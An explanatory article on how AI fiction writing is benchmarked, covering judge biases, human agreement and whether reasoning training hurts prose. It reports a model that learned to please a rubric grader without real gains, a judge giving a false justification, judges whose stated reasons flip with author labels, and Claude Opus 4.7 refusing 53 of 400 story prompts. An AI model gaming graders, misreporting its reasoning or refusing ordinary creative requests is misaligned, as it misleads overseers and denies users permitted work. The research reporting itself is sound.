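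In the original version, each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words, according to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*. Seven language models would each grade the beekeeper story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions. That makes 112 grades for one story and 56,000 for all 500. With so many grades, one judge's odd opinion of one story hardly affects a model's result, but a taste that all seven judges share would still affect it, however many stories they read.

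The questions covered character, plot, atmosphere, craft, originality and cohesion, as well as how well the story used each of the ten elements. This suggests six questions about the story as a whole and ten about its ingredients. If all 16 counted equally, a story with an average of 9.5 for its ingredients and 6 for everything else would score

(10 × 9.5 + 6 × 6) / 16 ≈ 8.2

A story with 8 for its required elements and 8.5 for everything else would get the same score, although most readers would probably prefer it. The two kinds of question overlap, because the judges had to consider whether each element belonged naturally in the story, and a good writer would be better at fitting the elements in. Later versions had about 18 questions, according to Schapiro and colleagues, and still combined required elements with narrative quality.

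*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports whether stories met the prompt's requirements separately from how well they were written, which is clearer than combining the two. Language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, marked each requirement as missing, partly met or met. They also graded craft, structure, originality, characterization and success in the genre from 1 to 5, and the checklist did not affect those grades. A story with a perfect checklist score would contain everything the prompt required, but it could still be dull.

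### When the best models all score near the top

Once the best models meet nearly every requirement on a checklist, their scores are too close to rank them. This is called saturation, and it can happen while the models' stories still differ greatly in quality.

Grades for quality can saturate too. Paech replaced the second version of the Creative Writing benchmark because its judge could no longer tell the strongest models apart. The third version has harder prompts and adds the pairwise comparisons, but its rubric score still has a maximum. If that maximum is 100, GPT-5's score of 90.30 left later models less than ten points to gain.

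Grades can also hide differences between models that score well below the maximum. Motwani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write fiction using two methods. One had a language model grade the stories against a fixed rubric, and the other had it compare pairs of stories on criteria that the researchers introduced one at a time. On Mazur's graded benchmark, the original model scored 77.0 and the two trained versions scored 80.3 and 80.9, so the methods looked almost equally good.

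The two versions scored very differently on FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares pairs of stories. The version trained on the fixed rubric beat the original model 57.5% of the time, while the one trained on comparisons beat it 73.9% of the time. Different prompts and judges may explain some of this. Each test also used only 40 pairs of stories, which GPT-5.2 judged seven times each, so the evidence is weaker than 280 judgments would suggest. But human readers also preferred the version trained on comparisons, choosing its stories over the original model's 70.5% of the time.

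High grades also became misleading in the experiment, apparently because the model learned what the grader rewarded. As training with the fixed rubric continued, the model's grades rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original did not consistently improve.

Pairwise comparisons don't fully solve the problem. If the judge can't tell two excellent stories apart, its choices will be close to random, and the two models' ratings will move closer together.

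### Mazur's ranking in 2026

Mazur has since replaced the grades with pairwise comparisons. Language models compare two stories written from the same ten elements and rate how much better one is, and Mazur's software corrects for any tendency to favor the story shown first. The resulting ratings are relative to the other models in the ranking and centered on zero. As Epoch points out, a model's rating can therefore change when others join or leave, even if its stories stay the same. Epoch labels the original benchmark "Flawed". It stopped its record at the graded results of August 2025 because the new ratings can't be combined with them.

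In an April 2026 ranking of 23 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first, with a rating of 4.04 at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked highest among other companies' models. The ranges in the table show the uncertainty from the choice of stories and judges.

| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 3.04 (2.54 to 3.49) | GPT-5.4: 3.63 (3.37 to 3.91) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 3.15 (2.69 to 3.61) | Claude Opus 4.7: 3.34 (3.17 to 3.47) |
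| Z.ai | GLM-5: 0.52 (−0.07 to 1.10) | GLM-5.1: 0.48 (0.27 to 0.75) |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: −1.42 (−2.32 to −0.67) | Grok 4.20 beta: −5.72 (−5.93 to −5.51) |

Both OpenAI models in the table used medium reasoning. GPT-5.4 probably did better than GPT-5.2, although their ranges overlap slightly. The differences for Anthropic and Z.ai are too small to show progress. The only unmistakable change is xAI's steep fall to last place. However, the older xAI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was not the version xAI had promoted for its writing, and the newer one was a beta.

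Claude Opus 4.7 also refused 53 of the 400 story prompts. Mazur left these out of the model's rating, so the rating covers only the stories it completed. A writer who often got refusals might prefer a slightly weaker model that always answered.

GPT-5.2's fifth place is surprising, given Altman's criticism of its writing and its low rank among Arena's voters. Fitting ten required elements into a short story may suit a model built for demanding professional work. Mazur's ranking did not include GPT-5.1 or GPT-4.5, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 writes worse fiction than those earlier models.

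### Good stories that are all alike

Neither ranking penalizes a model for repeatedly writing much the same story. In Creative Writing v3, a model could give all three vending machine stories the same plot without losing points, because the judge grades each one separately. Paech reports how often models repeat words and phrases, but in a separate column.

Mazur examined this in a separate study of style and range, in which GPT-5 varied most across its own stories. That is a real advantage for someone who wants many ideas to choose from, though varied stories can still be bad ones. It also makes GPT-5 an exception to a general pattern. Schapiro and colleagues found that models with more general ability tended to give less varied answers to open-ended requests, with a correlation of −0.59 on one test of variety and −0.32 on another. (A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that one score predicted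 the other perfectly.)

### What a high rank shows

Creative Writing v3 tests only short English pieces written for deliberately difficult prompts, so even if the judge's taste were perfect, first place would not show how well a model handles a novel or works with a writer over several drafts. The documentation warns that models designed for role-play tend to score poorly because their prose is more conversational, a style some of their users presumably want.

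A high rank also partly reflects general ability. Schapiro and colleagues compared models' writing results with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.77 for Creative Writing v3 and 0.47 for Mazur's benchmark. Squaring these figures shows that MMLU-Pro scores can account for about 59% of the variation between models on the first benchmark and 22% on the second.

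The correlation was even higher, at 0.87, for the votes of Arena's human visitors, so it is not just a quirk of judging by language models. More capable models may write better, for example because they keep track of a plot. The companies that build them may also put more work into their prose. Either way, a new model that is better at most things will probably rise in a fiction ranking too. A rise would show that a company had improved its model's fiction in particular only if it were larger than the model's gains on other tests predict.

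## How well language-model judges agree with people

A benchmark that uses an LLM judge is informative to readers only if the judge's preferences resemble theirs. Researchers have tested this by giving such judges stories that people had already compared or graded. The judges often agree with people more than chance would predict, but how well a benchmark supports a release post's claim depends just as much on which way the judges err when they disagree with people.

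### What a Reddit preference measures

Fein and colleagues built the LitBench test from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. The test has 2,480 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as the one people preferred. The stories averaged 550 words and dated from January 2023 or later.

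Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose vote totals were within 25% of each other. The timing rule mattered a great deal, since a small model they trained on pairs chosen without it never matched the test votes more than about 65% of the time.

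Even after this filtering, upvotes don't show that readers compared the two stories, since someone who liked one may never have opened the other. The researchers acknowledge that people also vote for social reasons. When they read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay, while many of the losers were dry or hard to follow. The votes mostly measure what entertains the forum's users, so a quiet story that MFA-trained readers admired could easily lose. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

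The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73.1% of the time. Four models from OpenAI and DeepSeek scored between 70% and 71%, and two small open models scored 58% and 60%. Because the test leaves out close pairs, these judges would probably do worse on stories of similar popularity. But 100% would be an unfair target, since a single Reddit reader wouldn't always agree with the majority either. The study gives no figure for how often one would.

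Training on 43,827 older pairs from the forum raised the best result to 78%. A Llama model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) reached that score, while a ready-made Llama of the same size scored only 58%. Such training teaches a judge to predict the preferences of the people who voted, which helps a company only if it wants to please similar readers. Training judges to write out their reasoning before choosing made them less accurate, at about 72%.

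People wrote all the stories in those pairs, but a company testing a new release needs a judge that can compare stories by AI. Fein and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs drawn from thousands of stories by two OpenAI models. The trained judge agreed with people 57% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The test was small, and stories by two related models are probably harder to tell apart than stories by two strangers on Reddit. A company comparing its new model with the previous one would probably face the same difficulty.

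### When 73% agreement gives the wrong winner

Suppose people compare stories by models A and B and prefer A's in 60% of pairs. An LLM judge that agrees with people 73% of the time could still rank B first on the same pairs if enough of its errors favor B.

Let p be the share of pairs in which people prefer A. Let a be the judge's accuracy on those pairs, and b its accuracy on the pairs in which people prefer B. The judge picks A when it is right about the first group or wrong about the second, so

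A's share of wins = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

and

overall agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Each of these three judges agrees with people 73% of the time:

| Judge's errors | Right when people prefer A | Right when people prefer B | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 73% | 73% | 54.6% |
| Slightly in B's favor | 69.2% | 78.8% | 50% |
| Mostly in B's favor | 58.3% | 95% | 37% |

With even errors, A still wins, but its Elo lead shrinks from about 70 points to 32. With errors mostly in B's favor, A trails by about 92 points, even though people prefer A. The second judge is the most worrying of the three because a difference of less than ten percentage points between its two accuracy rates is enough to erase A's lead.

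Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this bias. After 10,000 pairs, the third judge's result would still be wrong, despite a tiny margin of error. LitBench can't be used to detect such a bias either, because its stories come from many different people, so the judge's errors can't consistently benefit one model. Detecting it requires tests in which the judge compares stories by different kinds of author.

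### Perfect marks for AI stories

Tutone and colleagues compared a language-model judge with human raters and found that the judge favored AI stories. They randomly selected 100 human stories from a collection of r/WritingPrompts posts. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words from other prompts in the collection. A group of 115 people provided 441 sets of ratings, about two per story.

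The judge, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, graded each quality in a separate request so that a high mark for fluency could not influence the mark for originality. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written the stories. The table shows the average marks out of five.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | LLM judge: human stories | LLM judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
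| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
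| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the two sets of stories about equally, and the AI stories had statistically significant leads only in authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The judge gave the AI stories statistically significant leads on all 11 qualities. On average, people rated the AI stories 0.14 points higher than the other set, and the judge rated them 0.40 points higher.

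The two leads for overall creativity are almost the same, but mainly because the judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5, so the AI stories could lead by at most a tenth of a point.

The judge's rankings of the human stories also agreed poorly with people's. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People's marks for creativity correlated most strongly with their marks for qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's correlated most strongly with its marks for elaboration.

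The human ratings have weaknesses too. An average of two people's opinions is a noisy measure of a story, so even an excellent model judge couldn't have matched it closely. About nine in ten raters were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, which may have made human and AI prose more alike for those who read in Italian.

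### Do judges prefer their own kind?

Tutone and colleagues call the judge's bias self-preference, the tendency of an LLM judge to favor text written by itself or by other language models. Llama had written none of the stories, so it couldn't have been favoring its own work. A more likely explanation is that it favored predictable wording. Llama tended to give higher marks, even for originality and novelty, to stories with lower perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's wording is to a particular model. Language models generally produce predictable wording, so a judge that favors it would favor their stories even without identifying them as AI-written.

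The same tendency could distort a comparison between two AI models. If the prose of a company's new model is more predictable to the judge than the old model's, the new model could score higher even if readers see no improvement.

But other judges have shown little or no preference for AI text. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles, then asked people and 13 language models which passage better matched the style. Without being told who wrote each passage, people chose GPT-4's 55.3% of the time, and the models chose it 49.4% of the time. In a second experiment, 14 models compared passages written by all 14 of them with Queneau's and chose the AI text 54.5% of the time.

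The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Queneau and Wright are much stronger competition than a random Reddit user, and some of the models may have recognized a famous text. Matching a style is also a narrower task than writing a good story. Neither study gives a correction for self-preference that would work for all judges and tasks, so it needs to be measured for each.

### High marks for nonsense

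Reading GPT-5's fiction led Christoph Heilig to suspect that LLM judges give high scores to empty literary effects, and he tested this in March 2026. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked GPT models many times to rate each version's literary quality out of ten.

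The Star reported that the models consistently rated the nonsense higher. One of the most extreme versions, which included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", also received a high rating. Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and the effect persisted when he switched on their reasoning. Adding nonsense to an argument could also change how the models evaluated it, sometimes for the worse.

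The Star published no average ratings, so its report shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Even a small effect could matter on a leaderboard where one point separates two models, and a large one would cast doubt on any score from these judges. The test phrases are also much shorter than a story. A judge that rates one senseless sentence highly might still give a low rating to 700 words of such sentences because they have no plot.

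Henry Shevlin, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, agreed that the models' judgment could be "short circuited" in this way but doubted that people were so different. Some people admire prose because it is obscure. To settle the question, people would have to rate Heilig's sentences under the same conditions. If they also preferred the nonsense, the models would be agreeing with people, but perhaps not with the readers a novelist wants to reach.

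OpenAI gave no reply in the article, but Heilig thinks the company may have reacted to his work. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them. The model could also have learned the phrases from online discussion of his experiment. Either way, test sentences become less useful after they are published, because a model may recognize them without getting better at judging new ones.

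### How an author's name changes the verdict

Haverals and Martin, who first posted their study in 2025 as *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, mainly wanted to know how labels affect judgment. Some of their 556 human participants saw passages by Queneau and GPT-4 without labels, some saw them with correct labels, and some saw them with the two names swapped. The 13 language models judged under the same three conditions.

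| Judges | Chose AI text, no labels | Chose AI text, correct labels | Chose AI text, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the AI text's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the models. All 13 models showed a stronger effect than people. The result was similar when the researchers replaced the authors' names with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame can't fully explain the effect.

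One exercise required a passage without the letter "e", and GPT-4's version contained nine. The models chose this version 28.9% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 63.9% of the time when the label credited a human. Among people, its share fell from 38.7% to 18.2% when they thought a person had written it. GPT-4o Mini's explanation for its choice included the false claim that the passage had left out the letter.

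The models' explanations often changed with the labels. For an exercise in Cockney dialect, models that saw the correct labels praised Wright's heavy phonetic spelling as authentic. With the labels reversed, some called the same spelling caricatured or almost incomprehensible. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of such explanations. When a model cited vocabulary, rule-following or genre in both explanations, it used the point to support a different text after the swap about 30% of the time, compared with 9% for clarity. A judge's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of why it preferred a story, and a company that quotes them in a release post adds little evidence beyond the score.

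Hiding the author's name prevents the label effect, and the major fiction benchmarks don't need to show it. But a story's content can also reveal its author. OpenAI's grief story has a chatbot as its narrator, and a judge may react to such a story as it would to a label. The label effect works against AI text, while the bias in Tutone and colleagues' study favors it. A judge could in principle have both biases if it favored the style of AI prose but marked a story down after learning that an AI wrote it.

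### What LLM judges do well

LLM judges are popular largely because they are cheap. A full run of Creative Writing v3 costs about as much as one comparison by an MFA-trained reader in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. A developer can therefore use a judge after every change to a model and save human readers for the important versions.

*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare five ways of having language models write science fiction. With 100 prompts per method and three readings per story, GPT-4o did 1,500 readings for each writing model tested. Nine students also graded stories on the same criteria, but they read only stories that one small model produced with the researchers' own method. Their grades can show whether people and GPT-4o gave those stories similar marks, but not whether people would have ranked the five methods in the same order, which is the conclusion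 GPT-4o's grades were meant to support.

Language models can also be very consistent. In *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded 100 stories on their treatment of culture, emotion and philosophical questions, and revised each grade over five rounds. By the last round, 98.8% of the grades had settled. On a sample of 30 stories, its grades correlated at 0.775 with those of a Claude model, which graded about half a point lower but ranked the stories similarly.

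GPT-5-mini also did not favor the AI stories here. Its average score was 4.02 out of five for the 50 stories by canonical authors such as Chekhov and Woolf, 3.85 for 30 stories from old pulp magazines, and 2.83 for 20 stories by older language models. The gap between the canonical and pulp stories was small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between the canonical and AI stories was not.

These results are less impressive because GPT-5-mini gave nearly the same grades when it was shown only each work's title and author, with averages differing by no more than 0.05 points. Wang and Zhou see this as a sign of robustness, but if a judge gives Chekhov the same grade with or without the story, the grade may reflect his reputation. They reply that the AI stories had no reputation and still received similar grades in both conditions, although a generic title might have been enough to suggest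 a low grade.

Reputation also complicates the results of *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026). DeepSeek R1 sorted 30 texts into six levels, from celebrated novels to anonymous forum posts, and got 24 right. In its reasoning, it named the author or work for six of them. It gave an average of 9.5 out of 10 to the four celebrated novels it recognized and 8 to the one it didn't, James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*.

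Moëll then damaged five famous passages in controlled ways. Simplifying the structure lowered a passage's score by 2.8 points on average, making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3, and making all the changes at once lowered it by 5.6. Replacing the vocabulary with simpler words lowered it by only about 0.4. This is the best evidence here that a judge can respond to more than impressive words. It contrasts with Heilig's result, but the two are compatible because a model could give high marks to both a plain, well-built paragraph and ornate nonsense. Also, noticing that a passage by Woolf has been flattened is far easier than choosing between two competent stories by successive AI models.

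The closest match between a judge and people on a question like that comes from an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues trained a model on comparisons. GPT-5.2 and human readers both preferred the trained version to the original, by nearly the same margin. But training had changed the model's stories a lot, and a judge that detects a large improvement may still miss small ones or report ones that don't exist.

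### Checking a judge on the models it compares

A company could check its judge by having people compare a few hundred pairs of stories from its old and new models. It would then count how often the judge is right when people prefer the new model and how often it is right when they prefer the old one. With those two rates, a and b, it can correct the judge's result for a much larger set of stories. If the judge gives the new model a share w of the wins, the share people would give it is

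p = (w + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the judge that gave model A 37% of the wins, the corrected share is (0.37 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.583 + 0.95 − 1), or about 0.60, the same share people gave it. The correction becomes unreliable when a and b sum to little more than 1, as they would for a judge close to chance. It also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on the larger set, so a check on ghost stories wouldn't cover comic dialogue.

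The company would have to repeat the check for each release, because the judge may overrate a new model's style. A few hundred human comparisons would often be enough to show which model people prefer. The company could then use the judge on thousands more stories, for example to find out whether the new model's lead holds across different prompts.

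## Whether models trained for reasoning write worse

At a developer town hall in late January 2026, Sam Altman took a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he answered. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said OpenAI had decided, "for good reason", to put most of its effort into making the model "super good at intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering". He added that the company had limited capacity and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

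Altman's answer is the strongest report that a model built for reasoning wrote worse than an older one, because executives rarely criticize a product they are still selling and he knew how OpenAI had divided its work. But neither the question nor the answer was specifically about fiction. In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins reported one reviewer's complaints about a "flatter tone", worse translation, a weaker instant mode and mistakes in reading long documents. Of these, only the tone has much to do with stories. Still, Arena's voters ranked GPT-5.2 far below GPT-4.5 for creative writing, so the problem probably extended to fiction.

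OpenAI had seen something similar with its first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a blind test in which human trainers compared the model's answers with GPT-4o's. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing", which could include letters and speeches as well as stories. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1-preview scored 44.6% and GPT-4o 9.3%, so much stronger reasoning had not improved this kind of writing.

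### Four possible causes

A new reasoning model can differ from an older model in several ways at once, and each could affect its fiction. The company may have spent less effort on writing, or started from a smaller or otherwise different base model (the model before post-training). Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may have changed the model's style. Thinking before answering may also harm the prose. The table shows how to test each cause separately.

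| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort on writing | Two models with the same reasoning training, one with more post-training on writing | The model with more training on writing writes better |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | One model before and after that training, with thinking off both times | The stories get worse |
| Thinking before answering | One finished model with thinking on and off | The stories are worse with thinking on |
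| A different base model | Two base models after identical post-training | One base model leads to worse stories |

Outsiders can run only the on-and-off test on most commercial models, and only if the company lets users turn reasoning on and off. The other tests require versions of a model that companies usually don't release.

Altman blamed neglect. But OpenAI's work on coding presumably included reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which could have changed GPT-5.2's style as well as taking staff and computing power away from writing. The base model may matter too. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 as its largest chat model up to that point and did not publish the size of GPT-5.2. The two models could therefore differ in their reinforcement learning, in the staff and computing power devoted to writing, and in their base models.

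Arena's creative writing ranking offers a little evidence. GPT-5.2 ranked much lower than GPT-5.1 even though both reasoned at the "High" setting, so reasoning before answering can't explain the difference on its own.

### Turning thinking on and off

Researchers have tested thinking more directly than the other causes. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model with thinking on and off, changing only its instructions. Thinking raised its score from 71.2 to 71.8 on one writing benchmark and from 71.9 to 72.2 on another, compared with a rise from 20.9 to 67.3 on a mathematics competition. Language models graded the writing, so human readers may not notice the small gains, but there was no sign that thinking made the writing worse.

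Liu and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning. In mathematics, the models often checked an answer or abandoned an approach that had failed, but in writing they mostly made plans. For example, a model might plan for a widow to find a letter in the third scene, then write the scene without checking whether the letter is believable.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to find and fix faults in its drafts while thinking, and its score on the first writing benchmark rose to 83.8. Much of that gain came from training in general, since a version trained without the revision method, first by imitating another model's outputs and then by reinforcement learning, reached 80.2. The remaining 3.6 points suggest that thinking helps more when a model uses it to revise. However, a language model also scored the answers during training, so some of the gain may come from learning to write what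 such models score highly.

A newer OpenAI model also scored almost the same with and without reasoning on NC-Bench, which checks AI fiction for bad habits such as clichés, weak dialogue tags and overwritten prose. On the part of the test with detailed writing rules, GPT-5.5 scored 89.6% with reasoning off (*GPT-5.5*), 89.1% with low reasoning (*GPT-5.5 (Reasoning, Low)*) and 89.1% with fuller reasoning (*GPT-5.5 (Reasoning)*). The half-point gap means very little because the model's scores on a single scenario often varied by several points. Avoiding the listed habits also doesn't guarantee an interesting story.

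Thinking doesn't seem to make stories much more alike, either. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories written with thinking on and off in two model families. Qwen3's stories resembled one another somewhat more with thinking on, with a similarity score of 89.8 instead of 83.5, while OLMo 3.1's resembled one another less. The researchers concluded that thinking has at most a mild effect on variety, and that the effect depends on the model.

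People's votes on Arena fit this pattern. Grok 4.1 ranked almost the same for creative writing with and without reasoning.

These tests suggest that thinking before answering probably does little harm to a model's writing. They don't rule out harm from reasoning training, because switching off a model's thinking doesn't undo the training. If months of reinforcement learning on code had made a model's prose flat, it could be just as flat with thinking on or off.

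### Two models from one base

The closest public test of reasoning training compares two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1. DeepSeek built both from the same base model and focused R1's post-training on reasoning, so the base model cannot be the cause of any difference between them.

For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates studying English or psychology compared stories by R1 and V3 without knowing which model had written them. The two models wrote from the same 20 premises, most of them from r/WritingPrompts. The students also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, once with GPT-5's thinking time set automatically and once with it set to high.

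| Comparison | Readers who preferred the reasoning model | Plausible range | LLM judge's preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and V3 | 42.9% | 27.4% to 57.5% | 95% |
| GPT-5, automatic thinking, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4% to 77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high thinking, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7% to 80.8% | 100% |

Readers leaned toward V3 over R1, but all three ranges include 50%, so none of the overall results is statistically significant. The study was too small to reliably detect a preference weaker than about 63 to 37. Its results are consistent with R1 being clearly worse than V3 at fiction, or slightly better.

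When the students judged particular qualities, they chose R1's stories 61.4% of the time for provoking emotion but only 39.3% of the time for being engaging. R1's stories might be intense but tiring to read. The result might also be chance, since the researchers made 18 such comparisons and would expect about one to look significant even if no model had an advantage.

Any two of the seven student readers made the same overall choice 51.9% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random. The researchers argue that this reflects differences in taste, because most of the readers were consistent about which qualities mattered to them, and all seven agreed on a few pairs in which one story was clearly better. Even so, preferences that vary this much between readers are weak evidence that either model writes better in general.

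GPT-5 beat GPT-4o even though many users had complained that GPT-5 was colder. These readers, who didn't know which model they were reading, chose GPT-5's stories for empathy about 69% of the time. Arena's voters ranked GPT-5 above the first version of GPT-4o and below a later one, so the result depends partly on which version is compared. GPT-5's sentences were also 6.5 words shorter on average, and readers tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. They may have liked this change in style, which need not have come from reasoning training.

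Besides training R1 to reason, DeepSeek also used different data and added a preference reward near the end. Nobody outside the company can separate the effects of these changes by comparing the two finished models.

Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can change prose style. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trained a Qwen model on writing, with a language model's scores as the reward. The model's sentence lengths, paragraphs and use of semicolons became less like those of human writers. Adding simple programs that rewarded more human patterns moved these features back toward human writing without lowering the quality scores. But the model was rewarded for its writing, so the experiment doesn't show that training on mathematics or code would have the same effect.

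*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models on tasks with checkable answers, adding a reward for resembling human examples to the usual reward for correctness. Compared with models trained on the usual reward alone, these models matched the human style better, produced more varied outputs, and improved as much in accuracy. If this also works for fiction, a company could train a model to reason without making its prose worse, but it would have to put some effort into style. Reinforcement learning and neglect would then together explain any decline in the prose, because the training would shift the style and nobody would correct it.

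### How predictable the next sentence is

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, February 2026) suggests that post-training could harm fiction by making models avoid the unexpected. Literary critics have long valued ambiguity and gaps that readers must fill in, while companies train models to be clear and confident.

Sui tested 28 open models on short stories from The New Yorker and on stories by skilled writers in workshops. Each model read a story up to a certain point and wrote the next sentence, at the same length as the author's. The model then calculated how surprising it found each of the two sentences:

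average surprisal = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i | the story so far and the earlier tokens in the sentence)

A token is a word or part of a word, n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If P is 1 for every token, the surprisal is zero.

The table shows the surprisal of the New Yorker authors' sentences divided by the surprisal of the model's own sentences. Post-training teaches an instruct model to follow instructions, and teaches a thinking model to do this and to reason before answering.

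| Model | Base | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |

Base models already wrote more predictably than the professionals, and post-training widened the gap. Sui suggests two possible reasons. Reward models tend to favor confident, unambiguous answers, and common training methods penalize a model for straying far from a reference version, which may favor safe wording. Sui did not test either explanation experimentally.

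The thinking versions of OLMo-3 were closer to the professionals than its instruct versions. This counts against blaming reasoning training in particular, because ordinary post-training widened the gap with the professionals at least as much in all but one case, where the difference was tiny. Post-training barely widened the gap in a Llama model and a Mistral model, so the widening isn't inevitable. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction training widened the gap by 38% in the smallest model and 8% in the largest. A company that switched to a smaller base model might therefore find that post-training widens the gap more.

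The table exaggerates the difference between people and models, because a model's sentences have low surprisal when the same model scores them. When Sui used a separate Llama model to score sentences by four instruct models, the professionals' surprisal was only 1.02 to 1.16 times as high as the models'.

Sui therefore relies more on another measure, which asks how much the earlier story helps to predict the next sentence:

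dependence on context = average of [log P(token | story so far and sentence so far) − log P(token | sentence so far)]

In a story about a funeral, the earlier text makes "Everyone wore black" much easier to predict, but not "The dog had learned to open the fridge." Context helped less in predicting professionals' sentences than in predicting the models' sentences, and this difference held up much better with the separate scorer. It was also about 25% larger for stories than for essays.

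On this better measure, however, reasoning training doesn't reliably make fiction more predictable. In the comparison with New Yorker stories, the thinking version was further from the professionals than the base version for OLMo-3 7B, equally far for OLMo-3 32B and closer for Qwen3-4B. In the DeepSeek and GPT-5 study, the reasoning models' stories were harder for a Llama model to predict than those of their non-reasoning counterparts.

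Less predictable writing tended to score slightly higher for quality. The scores came from a single reward model trained on experts' preferences, and their correlation with surprisal was 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models' sentences. Squaring these figures suggests that surprisal accounts for only about 1% of the differences in quality. In about a third of the cases, quality peaked at a high level of surprisal and then fell, which makes sense because random words would be extremely surprising but bad writing.

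This is also only a correlation. A good writer may produce unexpected sentences because the story needs them, and making dull writers less predictable wouldn't necessarily improve their stories. Heilig's example from GPT-5, in which someone counts the German language's teeth, is hard to predict but makes no sense. To show that predictability causes bad fiction, researchers would have to make one model less predictable without changing anything else and ask readers whether its stories improved.

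### Reasoning models that people liked

R1 was popular from the start with many people who wrote fiction with AI, which is evidence that reasoning training does not always harm fiction. Sudowrite, a company that makes AI tools for novelists, added R1 to its product in January 2025 and called its prose "stellar for its price" in *New Model* (2025). Sudowrite had added V3 three days earlier and could have compared the two, but its announcement did not say that R1 wrote better than V3. The company also had an interest in getting its customers to try a new model.

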